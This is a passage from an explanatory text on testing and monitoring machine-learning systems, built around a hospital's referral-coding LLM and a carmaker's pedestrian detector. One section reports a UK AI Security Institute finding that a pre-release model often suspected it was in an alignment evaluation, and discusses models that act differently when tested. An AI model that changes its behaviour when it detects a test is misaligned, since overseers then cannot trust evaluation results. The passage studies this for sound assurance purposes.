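Zhao and colleagues reply that assessors usually know something about a system before they test it. They ask how many miles a self-driving car must cover without a fatality to show that it is as safe as human drivers, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States in 2013. The answer is 275 million miles under classical statistics, but 69 million if the assessor is already 90 percent confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers.

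Strong prior confidence reduces the amount of road testing needed. An assessor who is 90 percent confident that the car meets its design goal starts with odds of 9 to 1. The required confidence is 95 percent, or 19 to 1, so the road test only has to roughly double the odds. A cautious assessor with weak evidence who starts at 10 percent, or 1 to 9, needs a test that multiplies the odds by 171. That takes 476 million miles of driving, which is more than the classical method requires.

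This is a real improvement, but the initial 90 percent confidence needs justification. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a simple safety channel that engineers have verified by conventional methods. A team that is confident in its network without such evidence is assuming most of the conclusion. Zhao and colleagues' method also cannot support a safety claim stronger than the original design goal, however long the car drives without a fatality.

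Simulation lets developers test a driving system over far more miles than they could drive on real roads. By 2020, Waymo, which runs self-driving taxis, had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and over 10 billion in simulation. A carmaker can also simulate a child stepping out from behind a van thousands of times, varying the speed, clothing and light, which nobody could responsibly do with a real child.

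Littlewood and Strigini revisit their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and accept that faster computers allow much more testing. Confidence in the results is then limited by how far engineers can trust the test equipment and the program that decides whether each result is correct. Suppose the carmaker's engineers think there is a 5 percent chance that their simulator makes dark coats unrealistically easy to detect. More simulated miles can't remove that doubt. The engineers have to recreate real recorded encounters in the simulator and check whether the network makes the same mistakes on the simulated versions as on the recordings.

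How much testing can show also depends on the system. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a program that receives ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing to meet the aviation target, while one that receives a single input a day needs 1.3 years. They warn that checking each answer often takes longer than running the program. At the hospital, the LLM could read 299 letters in minutes, and most of the time would go to the clinicians who code them. Littlewood and Strigini say they set no fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, though some readers credit them with one. They say the limit depends on the system and on the evidence a team can realistically collect.

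### What coverage, metamorphic tests and proofs can add

A statistical test estimates how often the network fails in conditions like those sampled. Other methods provide different kinds of evidence, but none gives a miss rate by itself.

| Method | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Code coverage | The tests have run the surrounding code | Whether the network recognises people |
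| Neuron coverage | Each neuron has responded to some test image | Whether those responses were right |
| Metamorphic tests | The output is consistent when the image changes in stated ways | Whether the original output was right |
| Simulation | The whole car copes with the simulated scenes | Whether real scenes have the same effect |
| Formal verification | No input in a precisely defined region breaks the property | Everything outside that region |

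Code coverage is still useful for the code around the network but shows almost nothing about the network itself. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) proposed a substitute called *neuron coverage*, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. In their comparison, ten random inputs ran all the code but activated at most 34 percent of the neurons, so neuron coverage at least distinguished small test sets from thorough ones.

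Later studies tested whether tests with higher neuron coverage find more faults. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2019) found no strong correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of natural inputs that the network misclassified. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) found that tests generated to raise coverage detected fewer defects and contained images that looked less natural. A neuron that responds to a coat may respond just as strongly to a curtain, so activating it is weak evidence that the network can tell them apart. The carmaker shouldn't use neuron coverage as a release criterion.

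Coverage of the operating conditions is more informative. The stop-sign example had 1,728 combinations of rain, light and other conditions. About 20 well-chosen combinations can include every *pair* of levels, such as heavy rain with low light. Testers of ordinary software have long used this technique. It ensures that common pairings are tested, but it can still miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine.

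*Metamorphic tests* check a relation between outputs, so the tester doesn't need to know the right answer for each input. If an engineer slightly brightens a street image, the network should mark the same pedestrians. If the engineer mirrors it, the marks should move to the mirrored positions. At the hospital, a letter with its paragraphs in a different order should keep its code, and adding "sudden loss of vision" should never make a letter less urgent. Tian, Pei and colleagues (2018) used this approach in *DeepTest*, adding effects such as blur, rain and fog to road images, and found thousands of erroneous outputs from three networks that predict steering angles.

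A broken relation is strong evidence of a fault, provided the changed input is realistic and the relation is right. For example, reordering paragraphs might change the meaning of a letter that says "as described above". A consistent result is much weaker evidence that the component works, because a network that never marks anybody would also pass the brightness test. Ten versions of each of 299 letters make 2,990 tests but only 299 independent letters, so the team can't use 2,990 in the formula for the miss rate.

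### What formal verification can prove at present

*Formal verification* of a network means proving a property for every input in a defined region. Many tools do this by calculating the range of values that each neuron can take. If one input lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0.1 and 0.3, then twice the first minus the second must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The tool repeats this calculation layer by layer. If the final range for the correct class stays above the others, no input in the region can change the result. The ranges grow looser with each layer, so the tool may have to split the region into many smaller ones and analyze each one separately.

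*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 verification tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with a proof in 1,982 cases and a counterexample in 1,182. Researchers built the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, in two months with an AI coding assistant.

The difficulty varies greatly between networks:

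| Networks | Parameters | Problems the best tool settled |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft on turns to avoid collisions | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Classifiers for small images in 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Classifiers trained to be easier to verify, with many problems chosen because they are hard | (not listed) | 38 of 60 |

The ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs. Some of the problems for these networks originally took days, but three tools now settle all of them within a limit of about two minutes each. Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, but some of its problems change only a single pixel, and some networks with tens of millions of parameters have fewer than six inputs. The vision transformers, a type of image network related to LLMs, had to be tiny, with about 70,000 parameters.

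The tools also prove only narrow properties. In the vision transformer problems, each colour value may change by at most one step on a scale of 255. In another set, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Such a proof rules out some surprising failures near a tested image, but an image of a person in a dark coat differs from the nearest training image by far more than these small changes. Nobody can specify the set of all images that contain a pedestrian, so no tool can prove that the network detects every pedestrian.

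Training a network for stronger guarantees makes it less accurate. One classifier of small photographs was right for 83.5 percent of test images, and the verifier could prove that 66 percent would stay right if each colour value changed by up to two steps. A network trained to withstand changes of up to eight steps was right for 57.2 percent, and the verifier could prove that 35.5 percent would stay right under changes of that size.

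The verifiers contain bugs too. Ladner and colleagues list wrong answers, or missing counterexamples, for eight of the 13 tools. One tool accounts for 955 of these errors, largely because of a late bug in how it reported counterexamples, and the winning tool accounts for one. A carmaker that relies on a proof should therefore confirm it with a second tool. It should also check that the car's hardware rounds numbers the way the proof assumes.

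For the carmaker, formal verification suits small networks with few inputs better than the camera network. If a small network used speed and distance to set the braking force, engineers might prove that it never brakes more gently as the gap shrinks. The hospital can prove nothing about its rented LLM, because it doesn't have the weights. Size would be an obstacle even with the weights, because the LLM is far larger than any network in the competition. The competition's language problems use a network of about 4,000 parameters that classifies sentences after an LLM has turned them into numbers, and the proofs cover only the small network.

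### Repeated runs of an LLM

The hospital's LLM may give different codes for the same letter even at fixed settings, because the vendor batches requests differently from run to run. The result of a single run therefore depends on chance in both the choice of test letters and the LLM's replies to them.

Suppose that of 299 urgent letters, the LLM always codes 290 correctly and miscodes each of the other nine in one run out of five. On average it misses 1.8 letters per run, a rate of 0.6 percent, but the chance that a single run shows no misses is 0.8⁹, or 13 percent. The statistical bound already allows for such luck, so the claim of "below 1 percent" would still be true. But the team would not know that nine of the letters are sometimes miscoded, or what those letters have in common.

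Running each letter five times would probably expose most of the nine. The team should record every reply and report the average miss rate, since each real letter will get only one run. Counting a letter as correct when most of its five codes are correct would hide the problem, unless the hospital also runs each letter five times in service and uses the majority code. Five runs of 299 letters give 1,495 replies, but they don't replace extra letters, because they show nothing about kinds of letter that the test doesn't contain.

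The runs should use the exact configuration the hospital plans to release, including the model version, prompt, temperature and the code that extracts text from each letter. Spreading the runs over several days and times of day exposes them to changes in the vendor's load, which may affect the results. The worst error is coding an urgent letter as 4, so the consultant may want a stricter rule for it, with clinicians examining any letter that gets a 4 even once.

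### Correcting for the errors of an automated judge

Ordinary software can compare the LLM's urgency codes with the clinicians' codes, but it can't check whether the sentence the LLM quotes from the letter supports the code it chose. Clinicians could check this, but not for thousands of replies after every change, so many teams use another LLM as a judge.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that a strong LLM judge agreed with people more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. It also found that judges could favour longer answers or the answer that came first. The models it tested are old now, but judges still need to be measured before they are relied on. Agreement of 80 percent is also far too low for counting failures that occur in a few percent of replies.

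The team needs two numbers about its judge. *Sensitivity* is the share of bad replies that the judge flags, and *specificity* is the share of good replies that it leaves alone. If the true failure rate is *p*, the judge flags:

flagged share = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for *p* gives:

*p* = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge flags 6 percent of replies, with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 97 percent. The true failure rate is then (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.97 − 1), or 0.03 ÷ 0.77, which is 3.9 percent. Of 10,000 replies, about 390 are bad, and the judge flags 312 of them and misses 78. It also flags 288 of the 9,610 good replies, so nearly half of its flags are false.

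The correction depends heavily on specificity, because most replies are good:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True failure rate if the judge flags 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 1.3% |
| 80% | 97% | 3.9% |
| 80% | 99% | 6.3% |
| 70% | 97% | 4.5% |
| 90% | 97% | 3.4% |

A two-point change in specificity affects the estimated failure rate more than a ten-point change in sensitivity. Clinicians have to check about 1,100 good replies to measure a specificity of 97 percent to within one point. They also need enough bad replies to measure sensitivity, and these are harder to find. If the judge flags fewer replies than expected from false alarms alone, the formula gives a negative failure rate. Small samples can cause this, but it may also mean that the judge's error rates have changed since the team measured them.

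Those rates hold only for replies like the ones that clinicians checked. A judge that did well on short letters about knees may do badly on long letters about eyes. If the judge and the hospital's LLM come from the same vendor, they may also make the same mistakes, in which case the judge will approve replies that the LLM gets wrong. The team should measure the judge again whenever either model or its prompt changes. When about 1 percent of replies are failures, a judge with 97 percent specificity produces about three false alarms for every real failure, even if it catches every failure. Clinicians should therefore decide the flagged cases themselves.

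### Models that detect a test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in service. That is true of a date function, but an LLM may detect signs of a test in its input and behave differently. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that in 96 percent of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such an evaluation tests whether a model acts against its developers' or users' intentions.

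The finding weakens a common argument for releasing agents, that the model did nothing harmful in testing. If nearly every test scenario makes the model suspect it is being tested, running more scenarios like them adds little evidence about how it acts when it doesn't suspect this. However, the figure doesn't show that the suspicion made the model behave better. It also comes from scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, which look very different from a referral letter, and a model has little obvious reason to sort letters more carefully in a test.

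The hospital can reduce the problem by making the test hard to distinguish from normal work. Invented letters tend to be tidy, with one complaint each and patients called "Test Patient 14", while real letters have spelling mistakes, old addresses and several unrelated problems. Before release, the records team can send incoming letters to the LLM through the normal interface and store its codes where no booking program reads them, while the nurse continues to sort every letter. This tests the LLM under nearly real conditions during the five weeks needed to collect 299 urgent letters. If the LLM does clearly worse on these letters than on the prepared set, the team should base its estimate on the live letters and find out what made the prepared ones easier.

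## Monitoring behaviour in service

The release test measures how well the LLM coded letters that arrived over a few weeks. After release, family doctors change their templates, clinicians revise guidelines and the vendor reconfigures its servers. The hospital therefore has to keep checking whether the measured miss rate still holds, and its existing dashboards won't do this.

### What an uptime dashboard leaves out

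A typical dashboard for a records system shows whether each service is running, how long requests take and what share of them end in an error. It will show an outage at the LLM's vendor within minutes. But if the LLM began assigning code 4 to every letter, the dashboard would show 2,000 requests, 2,000 valid replies and an error rate of zero, because the software can't detect replies that are valid but wrong.

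People outside the team therefore often notice a problem first. In *Nothing to Recommend It*, a talk on machine-learning outages, Underwood (2021) says this happens because a model's quality is hard to monitor. Relying on outside reports is more dangerous for the hospital than for a shop whose customers report odd recommendations, because the hospital's patients would already have waited too long by the time they complained.

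### Signals in order of delay

The teams can watch seven kinds of signal. The quickest ones are the weakest evidence about whether the outputs are right.

| Signal | Hospital | Car | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input validity | A page has no readable text | The image is black or frozen | Seconds |
| Input distribution | Letters get shorter | More of the driving is at night | Days |
| Output distribution | Fewer letters get a 1 | The camera marks fewer pedestrians per kilometre | Days |
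| Disagreement with a second source | The referrer wrote "urgent" and the LLM chose 3 | The radar detects something where the camera marks nobody | About a week, for a reliable rate |
| Human overrides | The nurse changes a code | The driver brakes hard when the camera has marked nobody | A week or more |
| Sampled expert review | Clinicians recode a sample of letters | Staff label a sample of recorded clips | Weeks |
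| Confirmed outcomes | A clinic finds that a "routine" patient needed urgent care | Crash reports and injury claims | Months |

The output distribution is easy to monitor, but a serious change may barely affect it. Suppose the LLM normally gives about 100 letters a week a code of 1, most of them correctly. A sudden drop to 50 would be obvious within days. But if it starts missing 5 percent of the week's 60 urgent letters instead of 1 percent, the count falls by only 2.4 on average. Chance alone moves the count by about 10, so the fall would take more than a year of weekly counts to detect.

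Overrides are ambiguous. If the nurse corrects fewer codes this month, the LLM may have improved, or the nurse may have stopped reading carefully.

Expert review is better evidence, but a random sample finds few misses. At the stricter limit of 0.8 percent, the LLM misses about one urgent letter every two weeks, among nearly 4,000 letters with other codes. Clinicians who reread 100 of these letters a week would find a miss about every 40 weeks. They will find more if they concentrate on likely misses, such as scans and letters where the referrer and the LLM disagree. They should still read some letters at random, because otherwise they will find only the kinds of mistake they already expect.

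An alarm doesn't identify its cause, which may lie outside the software. Underwood's talk describes an invented online yarn shop whose recommendations turn strange while its revenue falls. Warm weather has made customers want lighter yarn, and the shop's best supplier has run out of it, but the engineers suspect the model. At the hospital, a drop in urgent codes in August might only mean that family doctors are on holiday.

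### Measuring drift in the inputs

Software can measure drift in the inputs without knowing any correct answers. A common measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which compares two samples of a quantity such as letter length:

*D* = the largest value of |*F*₁(*x*) − *F*₂(*x*)| over all *x*

Here *F*₁(*x*) is the share of the first sample at or below *x*, and *F*₂(*x*) is the same share of the second. Suppose the hospital compares 2,000 letters from before release with this week's 2,000:

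| Length | Before release | This week | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 words | 10% | 14% | 0.04 |
| Up to 200 words | 35% | 43% | 0.08 |
| Up to 300 words | 65% | 70% | 0.05 |
| Up to 400 words | 85% | 87% | 0.02 |

If no other length gives a larger gap, *D* is 0.08. For samples of *n* and *m* letters, chance alone puts *D* above 1.36 × √((*n* + *m*) ÷ *nm*) about 5 percent of the time. Here that limit is 0.043, so the letters have become shorter. With only the first 200 letters of the week, the limit would be 0.10 and the same gap would not raise an alarm. A longer window detects smaller changes but takes longer to fill.

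A weekly test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate gives two or three false alarms a year. A team that runs such a test on each of 20 quantities should expect about one false alarm a week.

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a KS monitor on four models that flag harmful prompts. With a window of 100, the monitor detected 86.8 percent of the changes Leong introduced, after about 40 steps on average. These changes were large, from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. Leong notes that the test measured whether the monitor detected changes in the models' scores, not whether it detected a loss of accuracy.

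At the hospital, shorter letters may be just as easy to code. If a new guideline makes a formerly routine symptom urgent, the LLM's codes for that symptom immediately become wrong, even though the letters stay the same and *D* stays near zero. No measure of the inputs can detect a change in the correct answers, so whoever maintains the guideline has to tell the records team about each change.

### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs and their false alarms

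An *out-of-distribution detector* checks whether each individual input is unlike the training data, whereas drift statistics describe a whole batch of inputs. Some detectors measure simple properties, such as an image's brightness, and flag extreme values. Others compare the network's internal activations with those produced by the training data, and others flag low-confidence outputs.

Unfamiliar inputs are rare, so even a good detector gives mostly false alarms. Suppose 2 of the hospital's 2,000 weekly letters are abnormal, and a detector flags 90 percent of abnormal letters and 5 percent of normal ones. Each week it flags, on average, 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 abnormal letters and 1,998 × 0.05 = 99.9 normal ones, so about 100 of its 102 alarms are false.

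| Normal letters flagged | False alarms a week | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 20 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 47% |

Catching every abnormal letter would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 1.8 to 2.0 percent, so the developers should reduce the false-alarm rate first.

Whether 100 false alarms are too many depends on what each one triggers. At two minutes a letter, the nurse can read all 102 in under three and a half hours, which the hospital may find acceptable for finding two abnormal letters. The carmaker can tolerate only a much lower rate of false alarms, because a camera taking 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour. Even one false alarm per 100,000 images would return the car to radar-only braking about once an hour.

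### Whether the detectors catch the model's errors

An unusual input is only a problem if the model gets it wrong. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argued that developers should judge a monitor by how well it rejects wrong outputs. In one example, an image classifier was right 94 percent of the time on ordinary images and 80 percent on images brightened by a factor of two. A detector that rejected all the brightened images would discard four correct outputs for every wrong one. The opposite mistake, accepting a wrong output, is more dangerous. It can happen when the network fails on an image that closely resembles its training data.

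In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) tested whether monitors could detect when a network that finds people in photographs had missed someone. They measured how often a monitor gave a worse score to an image with a missed person than to one where the network found everybody. Three standard detectors of unfamiliar inputs did so 52 to 54 percent of the time, barely better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. A monitor trained on the network's own misses did so 93 percent of the time.

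With the trained monitor set to reject 5 percent of good images, the network found 84.5 percent of the people in the images that remained, compared with 64.3 percent without a monitor. The comparison favours the trained monitor, since the standard detectors had no examples of failures to learn from. It also did much less well on drawings, paintings, bad weather and other unfamiliar conditions, where the share of people found rose only from 29 to 34 percent on average. (The paper's conclusion gives 85 percent for these conditions too, which contradicts its own results.)

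*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) combines three monitors for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the operating domain. The second flags images with unusual brightness, colour saturation, detail or edges. The third checks for unusual values inside the network. The network made an error on 20 percent of 2,212 synthetic test images, under a strict rule for how closely the box it drew had to fit the runway.

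A monitor that rejected images at random would catch the same share of errors as the share of images it rejected. Their published rates allow that comparison:

| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | 20.5% | 23% |
| Unusual image | 19.1% | 20% |
| Unusual values inside the network | 10.6% | 20% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% |

Only the third monitor was clearly better than chance on these images. Together, the three caught about half the network's errors, but they also wrongly rejected images the network had handled correctly, which made up 31 percent of all images. The network was still wrong on about 18 percent of the images they accepted. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors currently reject too much for use in safety-critical systems.

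The image monitor did better on images the researchers had deliberately degraded. It caught every error on images with added noise, but only by rejecting nearly all of those images. At the mildest noise level, the rejected images included the 68 percent the network would have got right. A monitor like this is useful for detecting a damaged camera, but it can't separate correct outputs from incorrect ones.

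Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, find that common detectors don't distinguish an uncertain network from an unfamiliar input, and that larger models and more data don't fix this. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) reports that image changes that look alike to a person can affect detection networks differently. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) aims only to detect degraded images, not to predict whether each output is correct.

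Rules about how outputs should change over time are a promising alternative. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) used a monitor in a driving simulator to check that the network kept detecting any pedestrian within 30 metres with high confidence in at least 90 percent of frames. The network failed silently in 31 of 100 difficult runs, and the monitor flagged 29 of those failures. In one failure, glare caused the network to lose track of a pedestrian for 12 frames. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs, which supports a false-alarm rate below about 4 percent per run.

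In the other two failures, the network had confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose a new rule for such cases, but applying it requires the object's true label, which a car on the road doesn't have. A continuity rule also can't help with someone the network never detects. The carmaker could use a continuity rule alongside a monitor trained on its own network's misses, and report the share of misses each catches and the share of images each rejects.

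### Safety performance indicators

A team that watches dozens of signals needs to know which ones require action. A *safety performance indicator* is a measurement tied to a specific safety claim, with a limit beyond which the team no longer treats the claim as supported. Uptime isn't a safety performance indicator at the hospital, because no claim about missed urgent letters depends on it.

Suppose the hospital claims that the LLM misses at most 0.8 percent of urgent letters and that the nurse's second look catches at least half of those. At exactly these rates, the LLM misses 25 urgent letters a year and the nurse finds about one of them a month. The team can use that monthly count as an indicator and treat four or more as a breach. At the same rates, chance alone causes a breach in about 2 percent of months, or once in four years. If the LLM's miss rate rises to 4 percent, each month has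 a 76 percent chance of a breach. If it rises to only 1.6 percent, a breach would take about six months.

This count depends on the nurse as well as the LLM. If the miss rate rose to 4 percent while the nurse's catch rate fell to 10 percent, the nurse would still find about one letter a month, and both would miss about 112 a year. The hospital needs a second indicator for the nurse's check. Each quarter, the team can plant 20 letters that the LLM miscoded in development, after changing the patients' details and setting up software to prevent bookings.

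| | The LLM | The nurse's check |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Misses at most 0.8% of urgent letters | Catches at least half of the LLM's misses |
| Indicator | Urgent letters the nurse finds among those coded 2 to 4 | Planted letters the nurse finds, out of 20 |
| Breach | 4 or more in a month | 5 or fewer in a quarter |
| Action | The booking manager sends all new letters to the nurse's queue, and clinicians reread last month's letters coded 3 or 4 | A second nurse shares the list, and the LLM's permitted miss rate falls until the catch rate recovers |
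| Who decides that normal work can resume | Clinical safety officer | Clinical safety officer |

The first action takes 67 hours of nursing time a week, and the hospital can commit to it in advance only because false breaches are rare. If the limit were two a month, chance would cause more than three breaches a year, and staff would soon look for reasons to ignore them.

After a breach, somebody also has to revisit the safety case. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review, says that monitoring in service includes checking that the safety argument is still valid. It notes that an alarm about unfamiliar inputs can be a reason to retrain the model and its detector, and also to update the safety case.

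### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, released a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient every 15 minutes and sets off an alert if the score is above a threshold chosen by the hospital.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong and colleagues, 2021), a University of Michigan study, compared a sepsis model's scores with patient outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. At a threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18 percent) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67 percent). Only about one in eight stays with alerts involved sepsis. In 183 stays, about one in 38 of those with alerts, the model flagged a patient with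 sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, which is where an alert could help most.

The model's AUC was 0.63, meaning that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a 63% chance of scoring higher than one without it. Random guessing would give 50%. The researchers called the result substantially worse than the performance Epic had reported.

Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's reply that a higher threshold, with fewer false alarms, would suit doctors and nurses. But raising the threshold can't catch any of the cases the model missed, and would probably make it miss more. Part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis is correct on its own terms but objects that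 Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes. Two teams can therefore measure the same model carefully and get different results, so a hospital has to agree on how to define the outcome before it starts monitoring.

Drift may have contributed, since Epic built the model on data from three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. But the study doesn't show the model was ever accurate at Michigan. A hospital that watched only for change after installation could have seen steady scores and missed the problem.

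*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes another possible cause. The original model used antibiotic orders as an input, so a high score could partly reflect that a doctor already suspected an infection. In 2022, Epic released a second version that addressed the criticisms and let each hospital tune the model on its own patients.

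Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 visits at four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 and was higher than the original's at every site. With each site's threshold set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results. As of August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original.

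Results also depend on whether researchers evaluate the model per hospital stay or per prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied the new version without local tuning at three Boston-area hospitals. When they counted each hospital stay once, the AUC was 0.86, with 6 false alerts for every true one. When they judged the predictions hour by hour, which is closer to what a nurse experiences, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. When they simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later, better-timed alerts.

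The model ran silently during that study, so its scores could not affect treatment. A live alert can change the outcome it is meant to predict. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* evaluated the original model in two emergency departments where the alert was live throughout, and acknowledges that the alert may have prompted doctors to order antibiotics and cultures. The hospital's LLM creates a similar problem, because a patient coded 1 is seen quickly and may never become seriously ill, which could make a correct code look overcautious.

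### Three bugs at Anthropic in 2025

The hospital can't inspect its vendor's servers, and a vendor may itself take weeks to notice a fault. In August and September 2025, three bugs reduced the quality of replies from Anthropic's Claude models. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), the company's account, describes them:

- From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8 percent of requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread its traffic made this worse, and the share peaked at 16 percent in one hour on 31 August.
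- From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally made the models insert Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, or syntax errors into code.
- In the same week, a change to the software that picks each token exposed a compiler bug, which sometimes discarded the most probable token.

Anthropic fixed the routing error on 4 September, 30 days after it began, and was still completing some of the repairs in mid-September. Its benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measures had not detected the decline that users were reporting. One reason was that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a task can still succeed after a bad token. Another was that the three bugs had different symptoms on different hardware, which made the reports look random. Complaints rose on 29 August, but engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. In its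 incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for the detailed reports that helped it isolate the bugs.

An uptime dashboard at the hospital would have looked normal throughout. Even at the initial 0.8 percent, this bug alone would have used up all of the hospital's stricter limit if the LLM had miscoded every affected urgent letter.

Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and running them continuously on the systems that serve customers. The hospital can do a small version of this by sending a fixed set of letters with known codes through the live interface every night. With 299 letters, a fault in 16 percent of requests would affect about 48, and the team would probably notice if it changed many of their codes. A fault in 0.8 percent would affect two or three, which the team could easily mistake for ordinary variation. As in the release test,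 the team should spread some of these letters through the working day.

Anthropic still depended on its users to find problems after it added more evaluations. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three further problems in March and April 2026, which affected Anthropic's coding tool and related products but not the interface a hospital would use. One bug made the tool discard its earlier reasoning at every turn of a conversation instead of only once. The change had passed code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff, and engineers took over a week to confirm the cause. An instruction to write shorter replies also passed several weeks of testing, and only a broader set of evaluations revealed a 3 percent drop. Anthropic again credited user reports. Some users were dissatisfied, and Fortune (2026) reports that several cancelled their subscriptions.

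The hospital therefore needs an easy way for staff to report a strange code, and someone to compare the reports with a dated list of changes. A programmer notices bad program code within minutes, but a booking clerk who sees a 4 has no reason to doubt it, so reports won't be enough on their own.

### What to log, and who may read it

When a clinic reports that a patient waited too long, investigators have to reconstruct what happened to one letter months earlier, but the old records system may have kept only the final code. The carmaker also has to reconstruct events after a crash.

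| Question | Hospital's log | Car's log |
|---|---|---|
| What went in? | The letter's reference number and the exact text sent | Images, radar readings and speed for the seconds before the event |
| What produced the output? | LLM version, prompt version and settings | Versions of the network and the braking code |
| What came out? | The full reply, including rejected replies and retries | Each detection, with its time and confidence |
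| What did the old software do? | The code it stored and the appointment it booked | The braking it commanded and the braking that followed |
| What did people do? | Who changed the code, and when | The driver's braking and steering |

The log should record the exact text the LLM received, because it may differ from the letter on file, for example if the software failed to read the second page. The log should also record when a check or a fallback took over, or investigators may wrongly attribute the resulting decision to the LLM.

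A car can't store all its camera footage, because 30 one-megabyte images a second add up to 108 gigabytes an hour. The software can hold the last 30 seconds in memory and save them when the driver brakes hard or the sensors disagree. It should also save a few clips at random, because failing to detect a pedestrian who then steps back onto the kerb wouldn't trigger a recording.

The hospital has to keep its log longer than patients wait. If it deletes entries after 30 days and a patient coded 4 is first seen after three months, the evidence of any mistake is gone before anybody knows about it. But keeping a second copy of every referral letter that long is a privacy risk, so the team can split the log in two. Versions, times, codes and check results contain little personal information once the team replaces patient numbers with random ones, and engineers can use them every day. The text of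 each letter belongs in the patient's record, under its existing access rules.

Underwood recommends that engineers have no access to user data by default. Privacy experts would review ordinary requests beforehand. In an emergency, engineers could get access immediately, but it would be recorded and the experts would review the record afterwards. In the yarn-shop story, two engineers pull 200,000 customer queries to look for a pattern. The queries help them find the answer, but Underwood still treats pulling them as a privacy mistake.

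These protections can slow an investigation. Anthropic's privacy controls limited its engineers' access to user conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, so the engineers could not examine many of the replies they needed to reproduce the bugs. The hospital should decide in advance who may open the letters in an emergency, and include a clinician, because an engineer may not recognise a wrong code even when reading the letter.

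Blurring faces and number plates, the usual way to protect privacy, can damage the carmaker's evidence because the network may detect a person in the blurred image whom it missed in the original. The carmaker can use blurred copies for routine review, but it needs to keep the original images of serious events under restricted access until the investigation is over.

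## Changing the model and checking the change

The hospital's team will eventually have to change the system. Monitoring may reveal a breach, clinicians may revise a guideline, or the vendor may retire the LLM. The release test covered one combination of model, prompt and surrounding code, so changing any of them creates an untested combination.

### How a better average hides new errors

Suppose the records team tries a new version of the LLM on 1,000 letters with agreed codes. The old version got 900 right, and the new one gets 910.

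| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 870 | 30 |
| Old version wrong | 40 | 60 |

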